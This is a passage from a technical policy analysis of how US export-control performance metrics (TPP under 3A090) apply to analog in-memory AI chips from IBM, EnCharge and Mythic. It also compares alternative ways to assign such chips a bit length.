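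The 63.1 TOPS figure seems right, though an exporter might also argue that even this is too high because the digital circuits cannot keep up with the arrays. A digital unit in each core corrects the ADC readings one at a time, at up to 400 million a second, so 256 readings take 640 nanoseconds. At that rate the chip would sustain only 13.1 TOPS and have a TPP of 105. But the ADCs produce a number for every column within 133 nanoseconds, and IBM's researchers give 63.1 TOPS as the peak.

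#### What the chip calls digital

Le Gallo and colleagues use almost the same wording as 3A090, calling the unit in each core a "local digital processing unit" and the eight shared units in the middle of the chip "global digital processing units". IBM would therefore struggle to argue that the chip has no digital processing units, although engineers' names for circuits do not bind BIS and the researchers chose these names before BIS adopted the term.

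These units also perform multiply-accumulates, on 16-bit floating-point numbers. Each unit has at least four circuits that multiply and add in one operation. If all these circuits ran at 400 megahertz, the 64 units would have a combined TPP of about 3.

| Reading of 3A090 | What counts | TPP |
|---|---|---|
| Digital-only | Digital units | About 3 |
| Whole-chip or interface | Digital units and arrays | About 508 |

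The two results differ by a factor of more than 150, but both are far below 1600. The chip likely falls under 3A991.p on the readings that count the arrays, since 63.1 TOPS is well above that entry's threshold of 8.

#### Measured precision

Of the three chips, only IBM's has a published measurement of its weight precision. Each cell contains four phase-change devices, two for positive weights and two for negative ones. Le Gallo and colleagues compared the chip's errors with those of a digital processor that had 8-bit inputs and outputs but less precise weights. With one device per weight, the chip performed about as well as a processor with 3-bit weights, and with two, its performance was between that of processors with 3-bit and 4-bit weights.

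The programming procedure suggests slightly higher precision than was measured. The chip adjusts a device until its conductance is within 5 units of the target, on a scale of up to 80 units for one device and 160 for two. If levels must be 10 units apart to avoid overlapping, there are 17 levels from −80 to 80 and 33 from −160 to 160, or roughly 4 and 5 bits. The difference presumably comes from noise, drift and cells that miss their targets.

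None of this changes the TPP, because the inputs have 8 bits and BIS counts the wider of the inputs and the weights. If BIS used the measured weight precision instead, 3 bits would give a TPP of 189 and 4 bits would give 252. A regulator could learn little from either number about what the chip can do. The chip scored 92.81 percent on a standard image recognition test, against 93.67 percent in software, after the researchers had trained the network to tolerate noise.

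#### Size and manufacture

Foundries' 14-nanometre processes generally use FinFETs, so the whole 144 square millimetres should count. The density is then 505 ÷ 144, or 3.5, which would meet the 3A090.b.2 threshold if the chip's TPP were at least 1600. A version with 204 cores instead of 64 would reach that TPP, and if its area grew in proportion, the density would stay at 3.5. It would fall in 3A090.b if it were sold for datacenters.

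The foundry presumption would apply to the 64-core chip because of its process, but it would be easy to overcome. IBM is an approved designer, and the arrays need only eight transistors per cell, about 34 million in total.

Another IBM chip, a 14-nanometre design published in *Nature* in 2023, sends vectors between arrays as pulse durations. Like the ideal accelerator that Ulmann and colleagues describe, it has no converter between layers from which an exporter could read a bit length. If a clock times the pulses, the exporter can count the possible lengths instead. A pulse of 0 to 127 ticks has 128 possible lengths, so it carries 7 bits. If the pulse can end at any moment, its precision depends on how accurately the next array responds to it.

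Both IBM designs are research chips with no price list and no datacenter marketing, so anyone classifying them has to rely on scientific papers instead of sales material.

### EnCharge's EN100

EnCharge AI grew out of research at Princeton University. Its arrays add up charge on capacitors formed from the chip's metal wiring, according to Flaherty in *PCIe cards tap analog in-memory compute for low power AI inference*. EnCharge announced its first product, the EN100, in May 2025. Peddie (2026) reports in *EnCharge brings analog compute to M.2* that the company has raised more than $144 million, with no new round since February 2025, and has given no price or date for general sale.

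EnCharge AI's *EN100* lists two versions, both made on a 16-nanometre process. The M.2 card for laptops has one chip, runs at more than 200 TOPS and uses up to 8.25 watts. The PCIe card for workstations and servers has four chips, runs at about 1,000 TOPS and uses up to 40 watts. Each chip contains digital processing units, including a floating-point unit and a RISC-V processor.

EnCharge's published specifications do not include the precision behind the 200 TOPS figure, as Peddie points out, and the company's software supports both 8-bit and 4-bit models. The figure could be for 8 bits, judging by power use. EnCharge claims up to 40 TOPS per watt for 8-bit calculations in the chip's AI cores, and at that efficiency 200 TOPS would take 5 watts, which is within the M.2 card's limit. But chip makers tend to advertise their fastest setting, which would normally be 4 bits.

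| Product | TOPS | TPP at 4 bits | TPP at 8 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| One chip | 200 | 800 | 1,600 |
| PCIe card, as four times one chip | 800 | 3,200 | 6,400 |
| PCIe card, at the advertised rate | 1,000 | 4,000 | 8,000 |

#### The single chip

At 8 bits, 200 TOPS would put the single chip exactly at the lowest TPP threshold in 3A090. The chip is rated at "200+ TOPS", so it is probably slightly above. The threshold applies only to chips designed or marketed for datacenters. EnCharge aims the M.2 version at laptops and edge devices, so that version is probably outside 3A090 at either precision.

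If EnCharge sold the same chip for datacenters, its classification would depend on its die area. At a TPP of 1600, the chip would be in 3A090.a if its area were up to 270 square millimetres, and in 3A090.b if its area were between about 270 and 500. EnCharge does not appear to have published the area, but an M.2 card of this type is 22 millimetres wide, so a square die that fits across it must be smaller than 484 square millimetres. A datacenter version would therefore almost certainly be in 3A090 if its bit length were 8. At 4 bits its TPP would be 800, which is too low for 3A090 whatever the area.

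Mixed precision could raise the laptop version's TPP. Many compressed models use 4-bit weights with 8-bit activations. If the chip ran twice as fast on such models, at 400 TOPS, the bit length would still be 8 and the TPP would be 3,200, which is below the 4,800 threshold.

Counting single-bit steps would change that. Le Gallo and colleagues list an earlier 16-nanometre chip from a team that included Naveen Verma, now EnCharge's chief executive. It has about 4.7 million cells but only 1.2 million 4-bit weights, so each weight takes four cells of one bit each. If the EN100 also stores one bit per cell and takes its inputs one bit at a time, each 8-bit multiplication combines 64 single-bit ones. Counting them separately would give a TPP of 200 × 64 = 12,800, which would put even a laptop chip in 3A090. This seems to be the wrong method, because BIS's worked example counts finished multiplications,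 but EnCharge has more reason than Mythic or IBM to want BIS to confirm that it is wrong.

#### The four-chip card

The bit length matters most for the PCIe card. If CSET is right that everything on a board counts together, the card's TPP at 8 bits is between 6,400 and 8,000. That puts it in 3A090.a whatever its market, although a license exception is available if it is not designed or marketed for datacenters. At 4 bits its TPP is at most 4,000, so it falls outside 3A090 if it is not designed or marketed for datacenters. If BIS rated each chip separately, the card would fall outside 3A090 at both bit lengths.

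| How BIS counts | Bit length | Not for datacenters | For datacenters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole card | 8 | 3A090.a, exception available | 3A090.a |
| Whole card | 4 | Outside 3A090 | 3A090.a or 3A090.b, depending on density |
| Each chip | 8 | Outside 3A090 | 3A090.a or 3A090.b, depending on density |
| Each chip | 4 | Outside 3A090 | Outside 3A090 |

The last column assumes that the dies are square and fit across the M.2 card. With four dies of just under 484 square millimetres, a card with a TPP of 3,200 has a density of about 1.65, barely above the minimum of 1.6 for 3A090.b.1. Smaller dies would raise the density.

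The card's market is less clear than the laptop version's. Peddie describes EnCharge's strategy as "outside data centers", with factories, shops, logistics and defence among its targets. But EnCharge AI offers the card for "on-prem servers" and multi-user environments, and promises datacenter performance. A company's own server room might count as a datacenter. An exporter who relies on the exclusion would do well to distinguish in its brochures between comparing a product with a datacenter and selling it to one.

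If EnCharge needed a full license for China, the card would pass both numerical tests for case-by-case review. Its TPP is below 21,000, and its memory bandwidth is 272 gigabytes per second, below the limit of 6,500. But the chip must also have been on sale in the United States by January 2026. EnCharge had filled an early-access programme but had not announced a general release, and BIS might not count early access as a sale.

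The EN100 can also run far below its peak rate. SRAM cells take up too much space to hold a large language model, so the chip keeps the weights in ordinary memory and loads them into its arrays. Peddie calculates that a model with 7 billion 8-bit weights could produce at most about 10 tokens (pieces of words) a second on one chip, because every token requires reading all 7 gigabytes. At two operations per weight, that is about 0.14 TOPS, less than a thousandth of the advertised rate. Serving several users at once would make better use of the arrays but wouldn't change the TPP.

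### How close each design is to a change in license status

The next table uses each maker's highest claimed rate. Mythic and EnCharge do not appear to have published measured effective bits for these products, so the table uses 4 bits as a low alternative. The likely entries assume that the makers keep to the markets they have mainly targeted so far, and the rows for cards count all the chips on a card together.

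| Design | TOPS | Stated input bits | Measured effective bits | TPP at 8 bits | TPP at fewer bits | Process | Likely entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythic M1076 | 25 | 8 | Not published | 200 | 100 at 4 bits | 40 nm | 3A991.p |
| Mythic M1108 | 35 | 8 (assumed) | Not published | 280 | 140 at 4 bits | 40 nm | 3A991.p |
| Mythic 16-chip card | 400 | 8 | Not published | 3,200 | 1,600 at 4 bits | 40 nm | 3A991.p |
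| Mythic Vanguard, one chiplet | 84 (estimate) | Not stated | Not published | 672 | 336 at 4 bits | Analog die probably planar | 3A991.p |
| IBM 64-core chip | 63.1 | 8 | 3 to 4, for weights | 505 | 189 at 3 bits, 252 at 4 | 14 nm | 3A991.p |
| EnCharge EN100, one chip | 200 | Not stated | Not published | 1,600 | 800 at 4 bits | 16 nm | 3A991.p |
| EnCharge EN100, PCIe card | 1,000 | Not stated | Not published | 8,000 | 4,000 at 4 bits | 16 nm | 3A090.a at 8 bits, 3A991.p at 4 |

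The choice between 8 bits and fewer starts to matter when a design's TPP reaches a threshold at 8 bits but not at the lower bit length. For a product outside the datacenter market, that threshold is 4800. The M1076 would have to be 24 times as fast to reach it, the M1108 about 17 times, IBM's chip 9.5 times, a Vanguard chiplet about 7 times and a single EN100 3 times. Mythic's 16-chip card would have to be only 50 percent faster.

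If the makers sold the same designs for datacenters, the relevant TPP threshold would be 1600, provided the density was also high enough. To reach it, the M1076 would have to be 8 times faster, the M1108 5.7 times, IBM's chip 3.2 times and a Vanguard chiplet 2.4 times. A single EN100 would already reach it, and so would Mythic's card. For Mythic's card, the treatment of planar dies would matter more than the bit length. EnCharge's PCIe card is already fast enough to meet the threshold in either market if BIS counts its four chips together.

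## Other ways to put a bit length on an analog array

The declared width of the inputs is one way to express an analog chip's precision as a number. BIS used a fixed factor for analog hardware in 2022, and circuit designers and computer scientists have their own methods. The table applies five possible rules to the reference chip, which runs at 83.9 TOPS with 8-bit inputs and weights. It assumes a laboratory measured the chip's effective number of bits (ENOB) as 5.

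| Rule for the precision term | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Declared input width (current rule) | 83.9 × 8 | 671 |
| Fixed factor of 8 for analog hardware | 83.9 × 8 | 671 |
| Measured effective bits | 83.9 × 5 | 419 |
| Input bits × weight bits | 83.9 × 8 × 8 | 5,369 one-bit TOPS |
| Mutual information | Depends on what counts as one operation | 671 or about 0.8 terabits per second |

The last two rules produce scores in other units, so BIS would need new thresholds for them.

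### How earlier US metrics weighted word length

From August 1991 to April 2006, exporters rated computers by composite theoretical performance, which multiplied the rate of operations by (1/3 + word length ÷ 96). An operation on 64-bit numbers counted as 1, and one on 8-bit numbers as 0.42. Weighted TeraFLOPS replaced that metric in 2006 and counted only floating-point operations on numbers of at least 64 bits, so the reference chip would have scored 0. At the time, officials wanted to catch machines for scientific work with national security uses, and that work needs long numbers. AI chips mostly use short ones, and BIS returned to weighting by word length in its 2022 chip rule, then revised the metric into TPP in 2023. An 8-bit operation now counts for an eighth as much as a 64-bit one.

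The Bureau of Industry and Security's *A Practitioner's Guide to Adjusted Peak Performance* (2006) lists four requirements for rating computers. The rating must be easy for exporters to calculate, independent of software, auditable by the government, and a single number for each computer.

Composite theoretical performance had stopped meeting these requirements. Exporters sometimes needed proprietary details of a computer's design to calculate it, and experts who had those details still disagreed about the answer. According to the Federal Register notice that introduced Weighted TeraFLOPS, people had suggested alternatives since 1999, from counting processors to including memory bandwidth. All of them raised problems of definition or required even more proprietary data. Some possible rules for analog chips have the same drawbacks.

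### Declared width or a fixed factor

An official can read the declared width of a chip's inputs from its datasheet and check it against the DACs in the design files. If the maker declared 4 bits for both inputs and weights, the reference chip's TPP would fall from 671 to 336 at the same rate. But relabelling alone should not lower the TPP that BIS uses, which is the highest that the chip is designed to achieve.

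A maker might instead lock the chip to 4 bits and sell the 8-bit mode later. The Bureau of Industry and Security's 2006 guide covered a similar case, computers that run faster once the customer pays an additional fee. When only the manufacturer or its agent could make the upgrade, the exporter rated the computer as shipped and recalculated after any upgrade. Under that approach, the locked chip would keep its score of 336 until the maker unlocked it.

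Under the current rule, exporters use the declared bit width for both digital and analog chips. But an 8-bit digital chip multiplies 8-bit numbers exactly, while the reference chip's results are accurate to only about 5 bits.

Under the fixed factor that the Bureau of Industry and Security used in 2022, declaring 4 bits leaves the score at 671. An official has to check only the rate and whether the chip is analog. A maker could still lower the score by disputing that classification. A 4-bit analog chip would score half as much if it were classed as digital, and a 12-bit digital chip would score a third less if it were classed as analog. The rule is also inconsistent, because an analog chip and a digital chip with the same speed and word length get different scores unless the word length is 8 bits.

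A fixed factor also makes mistakes in counting operations more serious. For the version of the reference chip with 1-bit input steps and 1-bit cells, counting finished 8-bit multiplications gives 10.5 × 8 = 84, while counting single steps gives 671 × 8 = 5,369. Under the current rule, counting single steps gives only 671, because each step has a bit length of 1.

### Measured effective bits

At 5 effective bits, the reference chip's score falls to 419. A datacenter chip with the same precision would reach 1600 at 320 TOPS, compared with 200 TOPS at its declared 8 bits.

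Someone would have to measure those bits in a laboratory. *Comprehending In-memory Computing Trends via Proper Benchmarking* (Shanbhag and Roy, 2022) describes a suitable test, which compares an array's ADC readings with exact digital results to find the compute signal-to-noise ratio. The ENOB formula can then convert that ratio into an approximate number of bits. The test requires readings from individual columns, which a finished product may not provide.

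Shanbhag and Roy collected data from more than 50 publications on in-memory chips and digital accelerators, and found that designers of in-memory chips typically did not report this ratio. They cite two papers as rare exceptions. BIS would therefore have little existing data to check a maker's figure against.

A laboratory could test the accuracy of a whole neural network instead, which requires only the chip's final answers. The test needs a large sample. By Shanbhag and Roy's formula, a tester who wants to be 95 percent confident of an accuracy figure to within 1 percentage point needs

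1 ÷ (4 × 0.05 × 0.01²) = 50,000 test images.

With about 5,500 images, the margin grows to 3 points. The choice of images also matters. Shanbhag and Roy warn that designers could make an inaccurate chip look good by picking images that are easy to classify. An exporter who wants a low score would instead pick hard ones. They propose an agreed set of networks and test inputs, which would help with both problems, but BIS would have to update the set as networks change.

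The 2006 approach rated a computer as shipped, on the assumption that only the manufacturer could unlock the extra performance. This would not stop the maker of an analog chip from lowering its score with poor calibration, because the owner may be able to recalibrate the chip.

The ENOB formula gives no usable number for a digital chip that returns exact results, because its error is zero and its signal-to-noise ratio is infinite. BIS would have to cap effective bits at the declared width. It would also have to test digital chips that use approximate adders to save energy. Otherwise, inaccuracy would lower total processing performance only for analog chips.

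BIS could avoid testing every chip by measuring a sample and setting one factor for all analog hardware. Weighted TeraFLOPS similarly multiplies a computer's peak rate by 0.9 for vector processors, which apply one instruction to a long list of numbers, and 0.3 for others. The Federal Register notice describes the 0.3 as a rough approximation of relative performance across a range of applications. If BIS chose a factor of 5 for analog chips, the reference chip would score 419 without being tested. However, the factor would be wrong for many individual chips, and BIS would have to revise it as designs improved.

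### Input bits times weight bits

Circuit designers compare in-memory chips that use very different word lengths. One chip might multiply single bits and another 8-bit numbers, so their plain TOPS figures are not comparable. Shanbhag and Roy solve this by converting every rate into one-bit operations:

one-bit TOPS = TOPS × input bits × weight bits

The conversion makes sense because an 8-bit by 8-bit multiplication consists of 64 one-bit products. It also lets designers compare arrays that multiply several bits inside each cell with arrays that build multi-bit multiplications from one-bit steps.

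The method has an unexpected advantage for export control because it gives the same score whether the exporter counts single steps or finished multiplications. That choice changes some chips' TPP by a factor of eight.

| Version of the reference chip | TPP, finished multiplications | TPP, single steps | One-bit TOPS on either count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit inputs, 8-bit cells | 671 | 671 | 5,369 |
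| 1-bit steps, 8-bit cells | 671 | 5,369 | 5,369 |
| 1-bit steps, 1-bit cells | 84 | 671 | 671 |

In the second row, a finished multiplication takes eight steps and counts as 64 one-bit operations. Each step multiplies one bit by eight bits, which counts as 8 one-bit operations, so counting by step gives the same total. For the same reason, adding a faster setting with 1-bit inputs would no longer raise the chip's score.

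Choosing a threshold would be harder. BIS's two example chips both have a TPP of 4800, but the one that runs at 600 TOPS on 8-bit integers would score 38,400 one-bit TOPS, and the one that runs at 300 TFLOPS on 16-bit numbers would score 76,800. If BIS set the threshold at 38,400, then compared with now, 8-bit chips would reach it at the same speed, 16-bit chips at half the speed, and 4-bit chips at twice the speed.

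Part of the difference between the two examples comes from the floating-point format. A floating-point multiplier multiplies only the mantissas and adds the exponents. The standard 16-bit format has an 11-bit mantissa, including the implicit leading bit. Using 11 × 11 instead of 16 × 16 would lower the second chip's score to 36,300, close to the first chip's. BIS would have to write such details into the rule.

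An outsider can check the score if the maker publishes enough about the design. Shanbhag and Roy recalculated throughput from the number of active rows, the number of ADCs and the time per reading, and used their own figure in the rare cases where it differed from the published one. An official could make the same calculation with design files.

The weakness of this method is that the score always depends on the weight's bit length, which has no effect under the current rule when the inputs are at least as wide. IBM's 64-core chip, for example, would score 4,038 one-bit TOPS if its weights counted as 8 bits, but only 1,514 to 2,019 at the 3 to 4 bits that its researchers measured. A maker could halve a chip's score by claiming that its cells have 16 usable levels instead of 256. The problem hardly arises for digital chips, whose weights have a definite length.

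Multiplying the bit lengths also ignores noise. The reference chip would score 5,369 whether its ENOB was 5 or 8. Shanbhag and Roy chose not to adjust their figures for ADC precision, partly "to preempt controversy". If specialists could not expect to agree on such an adjustment in a survey of published chips, BIS would probably find it even harder to defend one if an exporter challenged it.

### Mutual information

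In August 2025 Hawkins and Vuduc proposed measuring computation in the way that Claude Shannon measured communication. They treat an operation as a channel that carries information from its inputs to its outputs. The amount it carries is the mutual information between the two:

I(X;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|X)

X stands for the inputs and Y for the outputs. H(Y) is the entropy of the output, or how uncertain it is, in bits. An output that is equally likely to be any of 256 values has an entropy of 8 bits. H(Y|X) is the uncertainty that remains once you know the inputs, and it is zero if the hardware always produces the same output from the same inputs.

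The mutual information depends on the data, so Hawkins and Vuduc rate hardware by the highest value that any mix of inputs could produce. Multiplying this value by the number of operations per second gives a score in bits per second. The mutual information cannot exceed the number of input bits or the number of output bits, whichever is smaller. For example, a circuit that compares two 8-bit numbers takes in 16 bits but outputs only a yes or no, so its limit is 1 bit.

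The true figure can be lower than this bound. Two 2-bit numbers have 4 bits in total and form 16 pairs, but these give only seven different products: 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 6 and 9. The product therefore carries at most log₂ 7, or about 2.8 bits.

Noise lowers the mutual information by raising H(Y|X). Suppose an array's 8-bit ADC could return any of 256 codes, but noise spreads each reading evenly over eight neighbouring codes. Knowing the inputs still leaves 3 bits of uncertainty about which of the eight will appear, so each reading carries about 8 − 3 = 5 bits. In a digital channel, random errors in 5 percent of the bits remove about 29 percent of the information.

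The proposal is attractive for analog chips because it accounts for noise without a separate rule. But Hawkins and Vuduc develop it only for deterministic digital hardware and leave extensions to future work, so anyone applying it to an analog array has to decide what the channel is.

| What counts as the channel | Bits per result | Results per second | Terabits per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| One 8-bit multiplication, without noise | 16 | 41.9 trillion | 671 |
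| One column with an exact 24-bit sum | 24 | 0.164 trillion | 3.9 |
| One column with an 8-bit ADC | 8 | 0.164 trillion | 1.3 |
| One column with 5 effective bits | 5 | 0.164 trillion | 0.8 |

These are all upper bounds. The score for single multiplications matches the chip's TPP because the two inputs total 8 + 8 = 16 bits, and TPP multiplies the same rate by 2 × 8. The two scores would differ for an 8-bit input and a 4-bit weight, which total 12 bits but still count as 2 × 8 in TPP. Hawkins and Vuduc describe TPP's use of input widths as a rough approximation of their measure.

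However, each column of an array adds 256 products and outputs only their sum, so measuring at the column seems closer to what the hardware does. The score is then about 800 times lower, mainly because the addition discards most of the information about the individual inputs. A neural network doesn't need that information because it uses only the sum.

Scoring by columns would also make it easy for chipmakers to lower the result. If the reference chip had 512 rows instead of 256, with the same timing and effective bits, it would do twice as many multiplications per second. Its TPP would double to 1,342, but its output would stay at 0.8 terabits per second.

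The same problem affects digital chips. A digital chip that matched the reference chip's rate and added 16 products at a time would produce 2.6 trillion 20-bit sums per second, or 52 terabits per second. If it added 256 at a time, it would produce 3.9 terabits per second. Its score would depend on where the designer divided one circuit from the next, much as the 2022 rule's count of operations depended on where one computational unit ended.

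Applying the measure to single multiplications would treat digital chips more evenly, but with some odd results. The standard 16-bit floating-point format has many bit patterns that all mean "not a number", and Hawkins and Vuduc calculate that its values carry only 97.85 percent of the information that 16 bits could. BIS's example chip with a TPP of exactly 4,800 would drop to about 4,697 and fall below the threshold.

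Checking a score would be difficult because a laboratory would have to estimate how often each output follows each input, then search for the mix of inputs that carries the most information. Hawkins and Vuduc note that communications engineers often report the bit error rate instead, because mutual information is hard to calculate directly. A laboratory could calculate the upper bound from a datasheet alone, but the bound on a single multiplication leaves out the noise that makes the measure interesting for analog chips.

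### The case for leaving the rule alone

The current rule meets the four requirements from 2006 better than the alternatives. An exporter can usually calculate TPP from a datasheet, BIS can audit it from the design files, and neither needs a laboratory. The score also stays the same when a customer recalibrates the chip or retrains a network to tolerate the chip's errors.

When a chip's effective precision is lower than its declared precision, the formula overstates its performance, so the rule may control a chip it would otherwise leave out. That is safer than missing a powerful chip, because the rule is meant to keep such chips from certain buyers.

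The mistake can still bring a chip under controls it would otherwise avoid. A datacenter chip that runs at 250 TOPS with 8-bit inputs and 5 effective bits has a TPP of 2,000 if its bit length is counted as 8, so its maker may need a license, depending on the die area. With a bit length of 5, its TPP would be 1,250 and it would fall outside 3A090. Counting 8 bits would put the chip under the same controls as an exact digital 8-bit chip of the same speed, although the analog chip might run fewer networks well.

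A more serious objection is that the declared width does not determine the score of every analog chip. Some arrays have no digital inputs whose width could be used. For bit-serial chips, TPP can change by a factor of eight depending on what is counted, whereas switching from declared to effective bits would change the reference chip's score by a factor of only 1.6.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) could settle how to count operations without changing the precision term. Its guide to Weighted TeraFLOPS told exporters to count results at the rate "visible to the programmer" and to leave out intermediate results. Under a similar note for TPP, the bit-serial reference chip would score 671, unless its maker also let programmers use the individual steps.
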